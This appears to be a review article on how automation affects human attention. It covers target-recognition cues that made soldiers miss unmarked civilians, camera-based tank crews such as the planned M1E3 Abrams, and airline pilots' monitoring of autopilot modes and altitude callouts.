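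### Protection, and the new American tank

The argument for closing the hatch is that snipers, shell splinters and drones can kill a commander who stands in the turret for a better view. In 2001, Smyth and colleagues described crews deep inside the hull, behind sealed hatches that would protect them from direct fire, artillery, and chemical and biological weapons. They also thought that powerful lasers, which can pass through periscopes, might force crews to use cameras. At night, thermal cameras show more than periscopes do. An unmanned turret also needs less armour, and the weight saved can make the vehicle easier to move.

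Drones have made protection more urgent. *How Russian Drones Forced Ukraine To Park Its M1 Abrams Tanks* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Ukraine's 425th "Skala" Regiment stopped deploying its M1A1 Abrams tanks after serious losses in two operations near Pokrovsk, until it can find a way to counter drones. The regiment still has some faith in tanks. Its experience is a good reason to put more armour between crews and drones, although cameras and an unmanned turret do not by themselves stop a drone from disabling the vehicle.

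The US Army is developing the M1E3, a new version of the Abrams. *M1E3 Next-Gen Abrams Tank Production Could Begin Next Year* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a crew of three in the front of the hull, below a remotely operated turret with an automatic loader. Cameras around the early prototype appear to let the crew see out with every hatch closed. The Army hopes the tank will weigh about 60 tons, compared with 78 for the latest model in service. Major General Glenn Dean said when the Army announced the programme in 2023 that the war in Ukraine had shown a critical need to build protection in instead of adding it on (Congressional Research Service, *The Army's M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program*, 2026). The Marines gave a similar reason for their 360-degree cameras, which should let crews operate with all hatches and doors closed. They are also buying more than 400 dual imagers, according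 to *Thales to supply Minerva cameras for US Marine Corps combat vehicles* (Singsit, 2026).

Whether cameras reduce a crew's awareness depends on what they replace. Under drone attack, a sensible commander closes the hatch anyway, so the alternative to a camera is a periscope. A Dutch field experiment, *Driving with head-slaved camera system*, compared direct vision, periscopes and a pair of cameras that turned with the driver's head and fed a helmet display. Direct vision was always best, but on paved ground the cameras gave better control than the periscopes in some tasks. Infantry in the back of a Bradley fighting vehicle have even more to gain, because they usually can't see outside until the vehicle stops and the ramp drops. The U.S. Army's *Greywolf Soldiers test potential upgrades to combat vehicles* reports that soldiers who tested cameras and tablets that showed them the outside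 before they got out were enthusiastic.

Adding cameras to an ordinary tank leaves the commander free to open the hatch when the danger is low. An unmanned turret removes that choice because nobody can stand in it. A hatch in the hull would give a lower view that doesn't turn with the gun. The M1E3's crew will probably be safer under fire than their predecessors, and may see more than they would through periscopes. They are more likely to miss things on a slow drive through a crowded town, where a commander standing in the turret might have noticed people's faces. A third crew member should relieve some of the overload that hampered the Israeli commanders, but the Israeli trials did not test a crew of three.

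No results from crew trials of the M1E3 are public. hartpunkt's *Kampfpanzer M1E3 und Schützenpanzer XM30 gehen in die Truppenerprobung* (2026) reported at the end of August 2026 that soldiers would soon begin testing the tank. InternetUA's *Армія США показала танк майбутнього M1E3 Abrams у дії* (2026) reported that photographs of it firing live ammunition appeared in October and that four early prototypes were due at Fort Hood, Texas, late in the year. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that one platoon of the 1st Cavalry Division is due to take the tank to the National Training Center in California in spring 2027.

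The results may stay secret even then. According to DOT&E's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV)*, the Pentagon's testers put their 2024 assessment of a newer Stryker with an unmanned turret in a classified report. Colonel Ryan Howell, the M1E3 programme manager, has said that a young soldier can learn to drive the tank in 30 seconds, but the Army has released no comparable figure for how much the crew notices from inside it.

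## Soldiers whose displays mark some targets and not others

A crew behind closed hatches cannot watch every screen at once, so the US Army wants software to help find targets. This software, called aided target recognition, detects possible targets in sensor data and points them out to a person, usually by drawing a coloured box around each one. The Army plans to put it in combat vehicles and in augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. An object without a box may be harmless, but the software may also have missed it or not been designed to look for it. The soldier cannot tell which from the display.

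### Gunners with perfect cues

Chen's simulation, in which gunners had cues for armed men but none for civilians, grew out of a staffing problem. As Chen and Terrence (2008) explain in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, the Army was planning a tank with a crew of three and a robot vehicle, but no extra soldier to run the robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often, which made the gunner the best candidate for the job. But even in the model, the gunner sometimes stopped searching for targets to deal with the robot. When researchers tested the arrangement with people, the robot cut the gunner's detection of targets by about 30%.

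To see whether cues could make up for this, Chen had 20 college students act as a tank's gunner. The tank followed a 4.3 km route for about 15 minutes and passed ten enemy soldiers and ten unarmed civilians. The students had to shoot the soldiers and call out the civilians. They also searched for other enemies with the robot, which either drove itself or had to be steered with a joystick, and answered a recorded question every 33 seconds. Each student did some routes without cues, some with the vibrating belt alone, and some with both the belt and the on-screen icons.

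With cues, the students found over 84% of the enemy soldiers, significantly more than without them. They also found more targets when steering the robot, answered more questions correctly and rated their workload lower. But they found only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without cues.

On a route with ten civilians, the software's cues therefore raised the average number the students missed from 5.5 to 7.2. In an hour of such driving, a gunner would pass 40 civilians and miss about 29 instead of 22.

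The most likely explanation is that the cues let the students stop searching. A gunner with cues could work on the robot until the belt buzzed, turn to shoot, and go back to the robot, instead of continually looking around the tank. Civilians never set off the belt, so the gunner would notice them only by happening to look. The better scores on the other tasks fit this explanation, and so does the finding that students found fewer civilians when they had to steer the robot by hand. However, Chen did not record where the students looked, and inferred their attention from how many civilians they found.

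The belt alone impaired detection of civilians more than the belt and icons together, perhaps because the icons were on the gunner's own screen. A student who checked them also glimpsed the street.

### False alerts and missed enemies

No real system will be as accurate as those cues. In the second experiment, 24 other students did the same job after hearing that the software was unreliable. Half used a false-alarm-prone version, which gave alerts for all ten enemies on a route but also eight false alerts. The other half used a miss-prone version, which gave no false alerts but missed eight of the ten enemies. Chen and Terrence put the reliability of both versions at 60%, because each was right on 12 of 20 occasions, ten with an enemy and ten without.

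A gunner whose cues are prone to false alarms can safely ignore the street while the belt is still, but has to check each alert because 8 of the 18 are false. A gunner whose cues are prone to misses can believe every alert but has to keep searching between them. In Meyer's terms, the false alerts should weaken compliance (acting on alerts), and the misses should weaken reliance (taking no precautions when there is no alert).

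The averages below cover three robot tasks, because Chen and Terrence added an easier one in which students only watched the robot's video.

| Share found or answered correctly | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets | 77% | 76% |
| Spoken questions | 78% | 83% |

Both of Meyer's effects seem to be present. The false-alarm-prone cues marked every enemy, so students who acted on all of them should have done as well as those with perfect cues, who found over 84%. They found 66%, so they must have failed to act on some correct alerts. With miss-prone cues, students found 5.5 enemies per route although the software marked only two, so they found at least 3.5 by searching themselves. That searching probably also explains why they noticed more civilians. With only 12 students in each group, though, neither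 the difference in enemies found nor the difference in civilians noticed was statistically significant.

On the two robot tasks that both experiments used, students in the second experiment found 44% of civilians with miss-prone cues and 38% with false-alarm-prone ones. Students in the first had found 45% with no cues and 28% with perfect cues. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different people, but it suggests that gunners watch the street least when the cues are perfect.

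The averages also combine two groups of students who behaved differently. Before the experiment, everyone filled in a 21-item questionnaire on how well they could focus and switch their attention, and Chen and Terrence divided them at the median score. Much as Meyer would predict, the high scorers disregarded some alerts when many were false and did their own searching when the software missed enemies.

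The low scorers did neither. They acted on false-alarm-prone cues and found about as many enemies as students with perfect cues. They still waited for alerts when the cues were miss-prone, and did badly, especially when they also had to steer the robot. Chen suggests that people who struggle to multitask have to rely on automation when they have it. If so, Meyer's account applies best to people with attention to spare, since someone who is already struggling cannot respond to a bad system by doing more of the work. The two groups reported similar trust in the software, so a trust survey would not have revealed the difference.

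A designer can trade misses for false alerts by changing the detector's criterion, and these results suggest that the best setting depends on the operator. False alerts did more harm to the high scorers, and misses did more harm to the low scorers. These results are too weak to justify choosing a setting for a tank. Each group of 12 had only about six high scorers and six low scorers, and the scores come from students' ratings of their own attention, which are only loosely related to how well people control it. The evidence is weakest for civilians. Chen and Terrence report that attentional control significantly changed the effect of the cues for these targets, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

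Both versions were also less reliable than a threshold that Chen takes from Wickens and Dixon, who pooled earlier studies in 2005 and concluded that automation with a reliability below about 70% was worse than none. The gunner experiment could not test this because all of its students had cues. Whether software meets the threshold also depends on how many quiet occasions researchers count. If Chen and Terrence had counted 90 on each route instead of ten, the miss-prone software would have been right on 92 out of 100 occasions, well above the threshold, while still missing eight enemies out of ten. When targets are rare, a buyer needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

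### The nuclear device beside the tank

A gunner might reasonably care less about civilians than about armed men. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) made the unmarked object the most important one, so low importance could not explain any failure to notice it.

Sixteen people took part, half of them civilians and half from the National Guard or an officer training programme. Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. The terrain held one hidden target at a time, which could be a tank, a soldier or a land mine. The participants had to find the target, say whether it was friendly if it was a tank or soldier, and give its compass direction. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. Once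 the target was in view, the arrow changed into a reticle (an aiming mark).

On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always close to a tank or a soldier. Participants knew it might appear and had been told to report it before anything else. The researchers gave it more contrast than the other targets to make it easier to see, but no arrow ever pointed to it.

Participants found the ordinary targets almost every time, and much faster when an arrow marked them. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank. Participants with military training showed the same pattern as civilians.

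A simple model of search helps to explain the cost. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses it to predict how much time a cue should save. If people inspect objects one by one and stop when they find the target, then on average:

search time without a cue = a + tN/2

search time with a perfect cue = a + t

Here N is the number of other objects, t is the time needed to inspect one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The cue saves time because the searcher no longer inspects half of the other objects first. But those inspections are also how a searcher comes across things nobody pointed out. A perfect cue reduces the chance of inspecting any particular other object before finding the target from about one half to close to zero.

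Detection of the nuclear device did not fall nearly that far. The device was conspicuous, and the researchers had placed it where participants would probably pass it as they turned towards the tank. On the other hand, the experiment may have made the problem look worse than it would be in the field. Each trial ended once the participant reported one object, so anyone who reported the tank first had no further chance to notice the device, whereas a real scout could keep looking. Still, participants could have looked around before reporting the tank, and their instructions gave them a good reason to.

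The arrows seem more likely to have done harm by cutting the search short than by freeing attention for another task, as the gunner's belt did. Yeh's participants also had to watch a bar on the display and press a button whenever it passed a marker. They did this no better with arrows than without, although the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

Yeh and colleagues also compared two ways of drawing the symbols. Screen-referenced symbols stayed in one place on the display, so the reticle showed only that the target was somewhere in view. World-referenced symbols shifted as the participant's head turned, which kept the reticle on the target. Participants found the nuclear device 17% more often with world-referenced symbols, perhaps because symbols that seem to belong to the landscape draw attention outwards. The improvement was statistically significant only when the device was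 near a soldier, and those trials had no arrow, so it is weak evidence that world-referenced symbols solve the problem that arrows cause. World-referenced symbols also made participants slower to give compass directions and less accurate at telling friend from foe, though the researchers could not explain the loss of accuracy.

*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes later experiments by Yeh, Wickens and others. Cues on a helmet display worked better than similar cues on a screen lower down, because people did not have to look away from the scene. But the graphics also cluttered the scene and made small unmarked targets harder to detect. Unlike tunnelling, clutter can affect someone who is searching the whole scene as carefully as before.

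### A checkpoint where the marks did no harm

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) mostly did not find the tunnelling they had expected. They had 40 active-duty soldiers each guard a checkpoint in virtual reality, wearing a headset, while a figure in camouflage walked towards it. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend to let through or an enemy to shoot. Some patterns were almost even blends of the friendly and enemy designs. About ten civilians were in view at any moment, and on most trials another appeared in a nearby window, which the soldier had to report.

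The guards did the task with no marks, with yellow boxes, and with a soft yellow glow around the figure. To imitate the faults of real software, the researchers deliberately put false marks on about a third of the civilians. Overall, the guards reported 87.5% of the civilians in windows. Neither kind of mark had a notable effect on how many they reported or how quickly.

The marks did not help with the main task either. Guards did not look at the approaching figure any sooner when it was marked, and they misidentified it about as often. This makes the result less reassuring, because people have no reason to search less when an aid doesn't reduce the searching they need to do. The figure always came from one of four places, so the guards hardly needed help to find it, and they may have learned from the false marks to disregard the software.

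Warden's experiments recreated the conditions that had caused trouble for Yeh's participants. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, while an unmarked target of higher priority appeared less often. The three experiments used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset, and a moving virtual-reality scene. Cues improved the search for the routine target in all three. People with cues also tended to miss the higher-priority target, but Warden describes this only as a trend.

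### Why the results differ

The three clearest results come from quite different tasks.

| | Chen's gunners | Yeh's searchers | Gardony's guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked event | Civilian near the tank | Nuclear device | Civilian in a window |
| How common it was | Ten on each 15-minute route | One trial in ten | About four trials in five |
| Where it appeared | Anywhere around the tank | Within 15° of another target | One of four windows, 12° to 31° from the centre |
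| Other work | Robot and spoken questions | Watching a bar | Telling friend from foe |
| Did marks improve the main search? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unmarked events found, without and with marks | 45% and 28% | 72% and 53% | About 88% throughout |

Rarity may explain part of Yeh's result, since people found the common targets almost every time and the rare one much less often. It cannot explain Chen's, because the gunners met as many civilians as enemies. Location matters more there. A gunner had to turn the viewfinder to see most of the street, so a civilian behind the tank was out of sight unless the gunner turned it that way. The guards could see all four windows without turning their heads. They reported 72% of the window civilians they never looked at directly, so they were often using peripheral vision. These civilians also kept moving, which made them easier to notice.

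Workload probably matters too. The gunners also had to attend to a robot and a stream of questions, so any time the cues saved could go to those tasks. The guards had only the approaching figure and the windows to watch, so they could use any spare time to check the windows.

Low statistical power is a poor explanation for Gardony's result. After exclusions, roughly 675 usable trials remained for each type of display. If those trials were independent, the difference between two displays would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a drop of 17 or 19 points, like those in the older experiments, but it could have missed a drop of two or three points.

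Low statistical power is a more serious problem for studies of rare events, because each participant can see only a few such events before they stop being surprising. Suppose 24 people each see four rare targets with cues and four without, and detect about 60% of them. The margin of error on the difference is then about 14 percentage points, so a real loss of ten points would usually appear as a statistically nonsignificant trend. Warden's trend therefore does little to contradict Yeh, and is roughly what a real but smaller effect would look like.

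These experiments suggest that marks cause people to miss unmarked things when the marks save a lot of searching and the unmarked things are hard to notice. No experiment has varied all of these conditions separately, so this interpretation is untested. If it is right, such misses are more likely in the situations the Army wants the software for, where soldiers have a lot to search and little time.

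### Whether missing civilians is a mistake

The drop from 45% to 28% may reflect a sensible use of the students' attention, since an armed man can kill the crew and a civilian usually can't. The students also did better at nearly everything else when they had the cues, which Chen does not recommend giving up.

Whether the cues do more good than harm depends on how many armed men and civilians are on the street. Suppose that cues raise the detection of armed men by 30 percentage points and lower the detection of civilians by 17. On Chen's route, with ten of each, the gunner would on average find three more armed men and miss 1.7 more civilians. The cues would then do more good than harm unless missing a civilian is more than about 1.8 times as bad as missing an armed man. In a busy town with two armed men and 60 civilians, the gunner would find 0.6 more armed men and miss ten more civilians,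 so the cues would do more harm than good if missing a civilian is more than a seventeenth as bad as missing an armed man.

Missing a civilian may not matter if the tank drives past, but it matters a great deal if the gunner is about to fire and the civilian is standing behind the target. Somebody without a visible weapon may also be a lookout, or may pick up a weapon later. Chen's students faced none of these consequences, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a real gunner would weigh them.

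Missing the nuclear device is more clearly an error, because Yeh's participants had explicit orders to give it priority. It was also easier to see than the tank, yet they missed it more often when an arrow pointed to something less important. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the cue influenced the search more than the priority did. This makes it doubtful that a commander could solve the gunner's problem just by ordering the crew to watch for civilians.

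### Changing the cue

Vibration is attractive because it gets a gunner's attention without using the eyes. In earlier experiments that Chen reviews, people responded faster to vibration than to visual alerts, though not always faster than to sounds. In the first gunner experiment, 65% of the students said they relied mostly or entirely on the belt and 15% on the icons. This preference almost disappeared when the cues were unreliable. In both experiments, students who did better on tests of spatial ability tended to prefer the belt, and those who did worse tended to prefer the icons. Chen worries that the icons take the second group's eyes off the scene, and suggests drawing the direction on the scene itself for them.

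However, the belt does not stop people from missing civilians. Students found the fewest when they had the belt alone. When people can feel a cue without looking toward it, they can more easily keep their eyes elsewhere.

A hard-edged box grabs attention, but a faint glow might point out a target without drawing the eyes away from everything else. The glow had worked in searches of still images, but it did poorly at Gardony's checkpoint. Guards rated their frustration at 45 with the glow, 38 with the box and 36 with no marks. Several said that the glow hurt their eyes, perhaps because its grainy edges seemed to flicker as the figure moved. Guards spent more time looking at their surroundings with the glow, but this did not help them notice the civilians in the windows. They reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those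 who appeared on a timer.

The box also had a small drawback, because guards using it let the figure come to about 25 metres before deciding, compared with about 27 or 28 metres with the glow or no marks. Gardony and colleagues now favour an ordinary box with a sign beside it showing how confident the software is. Confidence displays have reduced tunnelling in other computer-aided detection tasks, though people often misread them.

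Search depends heavily on the kind of information a cue gives. Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 25 people sit in a real room and look for one of 32 toy-block objects spread over a half-circle around them. They wore a HoloLens 2, a headset whose display is 43 degrees wide, so over three-quarters of the half-circle was outside the display at any moment. The cue was an arrow pointing to the object, a small overhead map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object.

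| Cue | Average time to find the object |
|---|---|
| Arrow | 4.9 seconds |
| Map | 6.7 seconds |
| Picture | 9.2 seconds |
| None | 10.2 seconds |

Errors fell from 18.8% without a cue to 7.3% with the arrow. Knowing where the object was helped people much more than being reminded what it looked like. Cues in the centre of the display worked slightly better than cues 15 degrees lower, except for the map, which probably gained nothing there because it covered too much of the scene. The benefits are large for a simple arrow, but Warden and colleagues tested it under ideal conditions, in which the target was always present, the cues were always right, and there was no unmarked event to miss.

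An arrow can lead a soldier to a target outside the headset's field of view, where a box would be invisible. Warden's later experiments combined the two, using one cue for the general direction and another for the exact spot. This dual cue helped most in the augmented-reality headset, whose narrow display often left the target out of view. It is the most promising of these designs for getting people to marked targets quickly, but it does not reveal targets that the software has not detected.

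In all three experiments, people tended to follow cues to the wrong object, and they did so slightly more often with two cues than with one. When both cues come from the same detector, a single mistake puts both in the wrong place, but they can still look like two pieces of evidence because they agree.

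## Pilots who monitor automated systems

An autopilot does the job itself and the pilot checks its work, whereas a box on a soldier's display only points to a target that the soldier still has to deal with. Airline pilots find nothing wrong in almost every check, while other jobs, such as answering the radio, need doing at once. They therefore have a reason to check less often.

### An engine monitor that sometimes fails

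In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this problem with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level. Gauges on the same screen showed engine temperature and pressure. Software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When it failed to correct one, the participant had to notice the fault and press a key.

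For some people, the software caught a constant share of faults over four half-hour sessions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The first group caught about a third of the faults that the software missed, while the second caught about four-fifths, although both had the same joystick and pumps to attend to. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

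In a second experiment, people watched only the gauges and caught nearly every failure, whether or not the software's reliability varied, so the faults were easy enough to see. People in the first experiment probably missed them because they were attending to the joystick and pumps. Parasuraman and Manzey later explained complacency in general the same way. Variable reliability may have helped because each period of low reliability reminded people that the software could fail.

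Even the better software missed one fault in eight, far more than an airline would tolerate. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real flying in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the software failed only once in a half-hour session. People caught the failure more often if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could also be because someone who has seen the software work perfectly for 20 minutes has better grounds for trusting it than someone who has just sat down.

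### Altitude callouts in a Boeing 747

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 focused on a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on it, the aircraft slowly descended and crashed into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work between a pilot flying, who operates the controls, and a pilot monitoring, who watches for problems. The monitoring pilot must also call out altitudes as the aircraft approaches or leaves them.

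In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well experienced pilots monitor a flight. They put 16 active 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Each acted as monitoring pilot for two arrivals and one approach, each about 16 minutes long. On an arrival, the aircraft descends through a published series of altitudes, so the next callout is always pending. On an approach, air traffic controllers assign altitudes one at a time, and the pilot gets breaks between them. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and volunteered no help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the monitoring pilot whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

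The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all of them. They did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. Interruptions are a more likely reason for this steady performance than the short watch of 16 minutes, since laboratory studies often find much of the vigilance decrement within that time. The pilots never watched for long without interruption, and at about a fifth of the spot checks they were talking or operating equipment.

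Pilots made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, compared with 42% of those that came due while they were doing something else. If they had done as well when busy, they would have missed about ten fewer callouts. They did not appear to avoid other work when callouts were due, perhaps because much of that work came from other people and could not wait.

Daydreaming had a more complicated effect. Pilots reported that their minds were elsewhere at 36% of the spot checks. The table shows how often they had made the most recent callout, grouped by what they said they were thinking about soon afterwards.

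| Thoughts after the callout | Callouts made on arrivals | Callouts made on approaches |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 91% | 70% |
| About something else | 68% | 92% |

Daydreaming was associated with missed callouts on arrivals but with successful ones on approaches. This is apparently because pilots on approaches saved their daydreaming for periods when no callout was pending, which is when 84% of their off-task thoughts occurred. The successful callout may therefore have led to the daydreaming, since a pilot who has just made one is free to think about something else.

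Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to distraction (nine), daydreaming (eight) or both (six). Many of these links could be coincidental. Pilots were busy at 19% of the callouts and daydreaming at 36% of the spot checks, so about half of all callouts would have had one or the other nearby by chance. The evidence that distraction caused misses is fairly strong, because success rates differed so much between busy pilots and those who were not busy. The evidence that daydreaming did comes mainly from 22 callouts during arrivals, of which pilots missed seven.

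The automation did not seem to cause the daydreaming. Monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often when their colleague flew by hand (33%) as when the automation did nearly everything (37%). The pilot's role mattered more, even at the highest level of automation, when both pilots were in effect just watching. Pilots reported off-task thoughts at 21% of the checks as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Responsibility for the aircraft may hold a person's attention even when there is nothing to do with the controls.

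Pacific Standard's *Automation Has Encouraged the Pilot's Wandering Mind* describes an earlier experiment in which 18 commercial pilots also reported more daydreaming when the automation was working smoothly. Off-task thoughts reached 25% when the pilots were not interacting with it. They spent more time thinking ahead about the flight too, which was part of what the automation's designers intended.

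The pilots in the 2015 study daydreamed as much at the start of a segment as at the end. By contrast, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2024) found that mind wandering rose from 11% to 29% among 31 students with no flying experience, who changed course on instruction and monitored altitude for 90 minutes while an autopilot did the rest. Casner and Schooler suggest that novices need time to learn how seldom a task requires their attention, whereas experienced pilots already know and can start daydreaming at once. The longer session could also explain the rise, since the professional pilots were not observed for 90 minutes without a break.

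### Changes of autopilot mode

An autopilot that is working correctly can still surprise a pilot, because its behaviour depends on its mode. In one mode, the aircraft begins its descent by itself at the planned point, while in another it stays level until the pilot takes an extra step. Abbreviations on the main flight display, called flight mode annunciations, show which modes are active. Some modes change when the pilot presses a button, and others change automatically.

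Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eyes to find out whether they check these changes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) had set out the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a simulated 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show a mode that was wrong for the situation.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent only 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciations. An average glance lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the main display. After each false change, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciation, but only one pilot noticed that it was wrong, and only once.

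The pilots looked 50% to 60% of the time, but a look led to recognition only about 3% of the time. Looking more often would therefore have helped very little. The pilots seem not to have thought through what the abbreviations implied, and knowledge tests showed gaps in their understanding of the more complex modes.

The false annunciations may have been an unfairly hard test, because they did not change how the aircraft flew. The pilots mostly watched altitude, speed and attitude, which all stayed normal. A pilot in a real wrong mode would eventually see one of those readings become abnormal, but this may happen late, for instance after the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started descending.

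Pilots also often fail to check genuine mode changes. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, crews experienced 247 mode changes made by pilots and 171 made by the automation. Pilots looked at the annunciation within ten seconds in 47% of cases, between ten and twenty seconds in 13%, and never in the remaining 40%. They were no better at checking their own changes than the automation's.

Other studies in Sarter's review support the general picture. When Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots and asked what the instruments showed, the pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They knew some mode was engaged but often could not say which. In a study of ten crews by Dill and Young, however, at least one pilot was looking at the annunciations for about 12% of the flight. That figure combines both pilots, and the flights included equipment failures and unexpected instructions,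 which may have given crews more reason to check.

Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of something without having looked directly at it. Some of the 40% of changes may therefore have surprised pilots less than their eye movements suggest, especially changes the pilots had just selected. The false annunciations are better evidence of a problem, because the researchers could test whether looking led to noticing.

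### How often an ideal observer would look

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure shows complacency only if the person was also looking less often than an ideal observer would.

The psychologist John Senders borrowed a rule from signal theory for how often an observer needs to look at a continuously fluctuating reading. If the fastest fluctuation has a frequency of W cycles per second, the observer needs to look at least 2W times per second to follow it. A pilot therefore needs to look every 30 seconds at an altitude reading that takes at least a minute to swing up and back. A pilot who looks only that often can still miss a warning that appears for five seconds between looks.

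A system that rarely fails needs a different calculation. Suppose that failures happen at random λ times an hour, that each look costs k in attention taken from other work, and that each hour of unnoticed failure costs D. Someone who looks every T hours leaves a failure unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so:

cost per hour = k/T + λDT/2

The first term falls as looks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when:

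T = √(2k/λD)

If a system fails once in 100 hours, and an hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as the effort of 20,000 checks, the best interval between checks is √(2/(0.01 × 20,000)) = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If the system failed only once in 10,000 hours, the best interval would be an hour. A system that is a hundred times more reliable needs a tenth as many checks, so it is sensible to check reliable automation less often. Even an ideal observer who checks every six minutes will notice two out of three failures more than two minutes late.

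Researchers can test whether people ration their attention sensibly by comparing their monitoring with a calculated ideal. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants, so sensible rationing of attention does not fully explain their poor performance. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient as trust grew. According to the paper, this casts doubt on complacency as the cause.

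Under the same model, people should look equally often however reliable the automation is, which seems to contradict the formula above. The best interval between looks can depend on how long a failure stays visible. If each fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, looking every ten seconds catches all of them, and looking every 20 seconds catches half of them for half the effort. Each catch takes the same number of looks at either interval. If a catch is worth that many looks, the person should look every ten seconds, and otherwise ignore the gauge. Reliability affects whether to look at all, but over a wide range it does not change the best interval.

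Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good reason to be careful about calling people in the laboratory complacent, because a person told to do three jobs at once, with no penalty for missing a fault on one of them, may have made a reasonable choice. The objection applies less to the findings on airline pilots. Casner and Schooler's pilots had to make a callout at every assigned altitude, so they did not have to guess how often to look. The pilots who failed to notice the false modes had already given their attention to looking.

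### Returning the task to the pilot

If people neglect an automated task because they have no part in it, doing it by hand now and then might restore their interest. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the joystick, the pumps and the engine gauges. People worked for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, then returned them to the software. In another group, only those who had been detecting too few failures took over. The comparison groups left the gauges to the software throughout.

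All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that did the ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more in the periods of automation that followed. The manual work may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or given them a break from a tedious routine. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

A fixed schedule of manual control worked in the experiment, and an airline could use one without knowing which failures each pilot had missed. The airline would need that information to choose which pilots should get a turn at manual control, but failures in real flying are too rare to provide it. However, failures were far more frequent in the experiment than in an airliner, and nobody knows whether ten minutes of hand-flying would make a pilot more likely to notice a fault that occurs once in several years.

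Other researchers have hoped to find better moments to switch automation on or off. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes a US Navy programme on automation that would switch itself in response to mission events or measurements of the pilot. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested whether body signals could supply such measurements. Thirty-one people did a newer version of the same simulation while wearing sensors that recorded brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and eye movements. The researchers paused the simulation 12 times to ask them questions about what was happening.

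On data that the statistical models had not seen, the signals accounted for about 36% of the variation in total awareness scores. They accounted for 26% of the variation in people's ability to anticipate events, 14% for perceiving them and none for understanding them. This is a meaningful result for something so hard to measure, but the signals are too weak a basis for deciding when to give a pilot control. The pilots in the mode experiment failed at understanding, where the signals were weakest.

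Handing over control can also cause problems. In one early experiment with 24 non-pilots, short periods of automation improved performance, with no ill effects after the return to manual control. In later experiments, people's workload stayed higher for a while after a switch. The US Army was still working on the problem in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which examined how handovers affect workload, awareness and trust.

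Training may be more practical for airlines. Sarter found that airlines had begun trying out eye-tracking in simulators to show instructors where trainees are looking. This should help with instruments that pilots never check, but it will not teach them what an annunciation means. Mumaw argued that pilots learn how to operate the modes but not enough about why each one exists and when to use it. Giving pilots more items to monitor looks less promising, since the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study were already required to call out altitudes and still missed a quarter of the callouts. Electronic checklists can also make the problem worse, because more automation may leave the pilot even less involved.

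### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft makers and some airlines have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and perhaps eventually flying with one pilot throughout. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded from its research that, with current cockpits, it could not show the cruise arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

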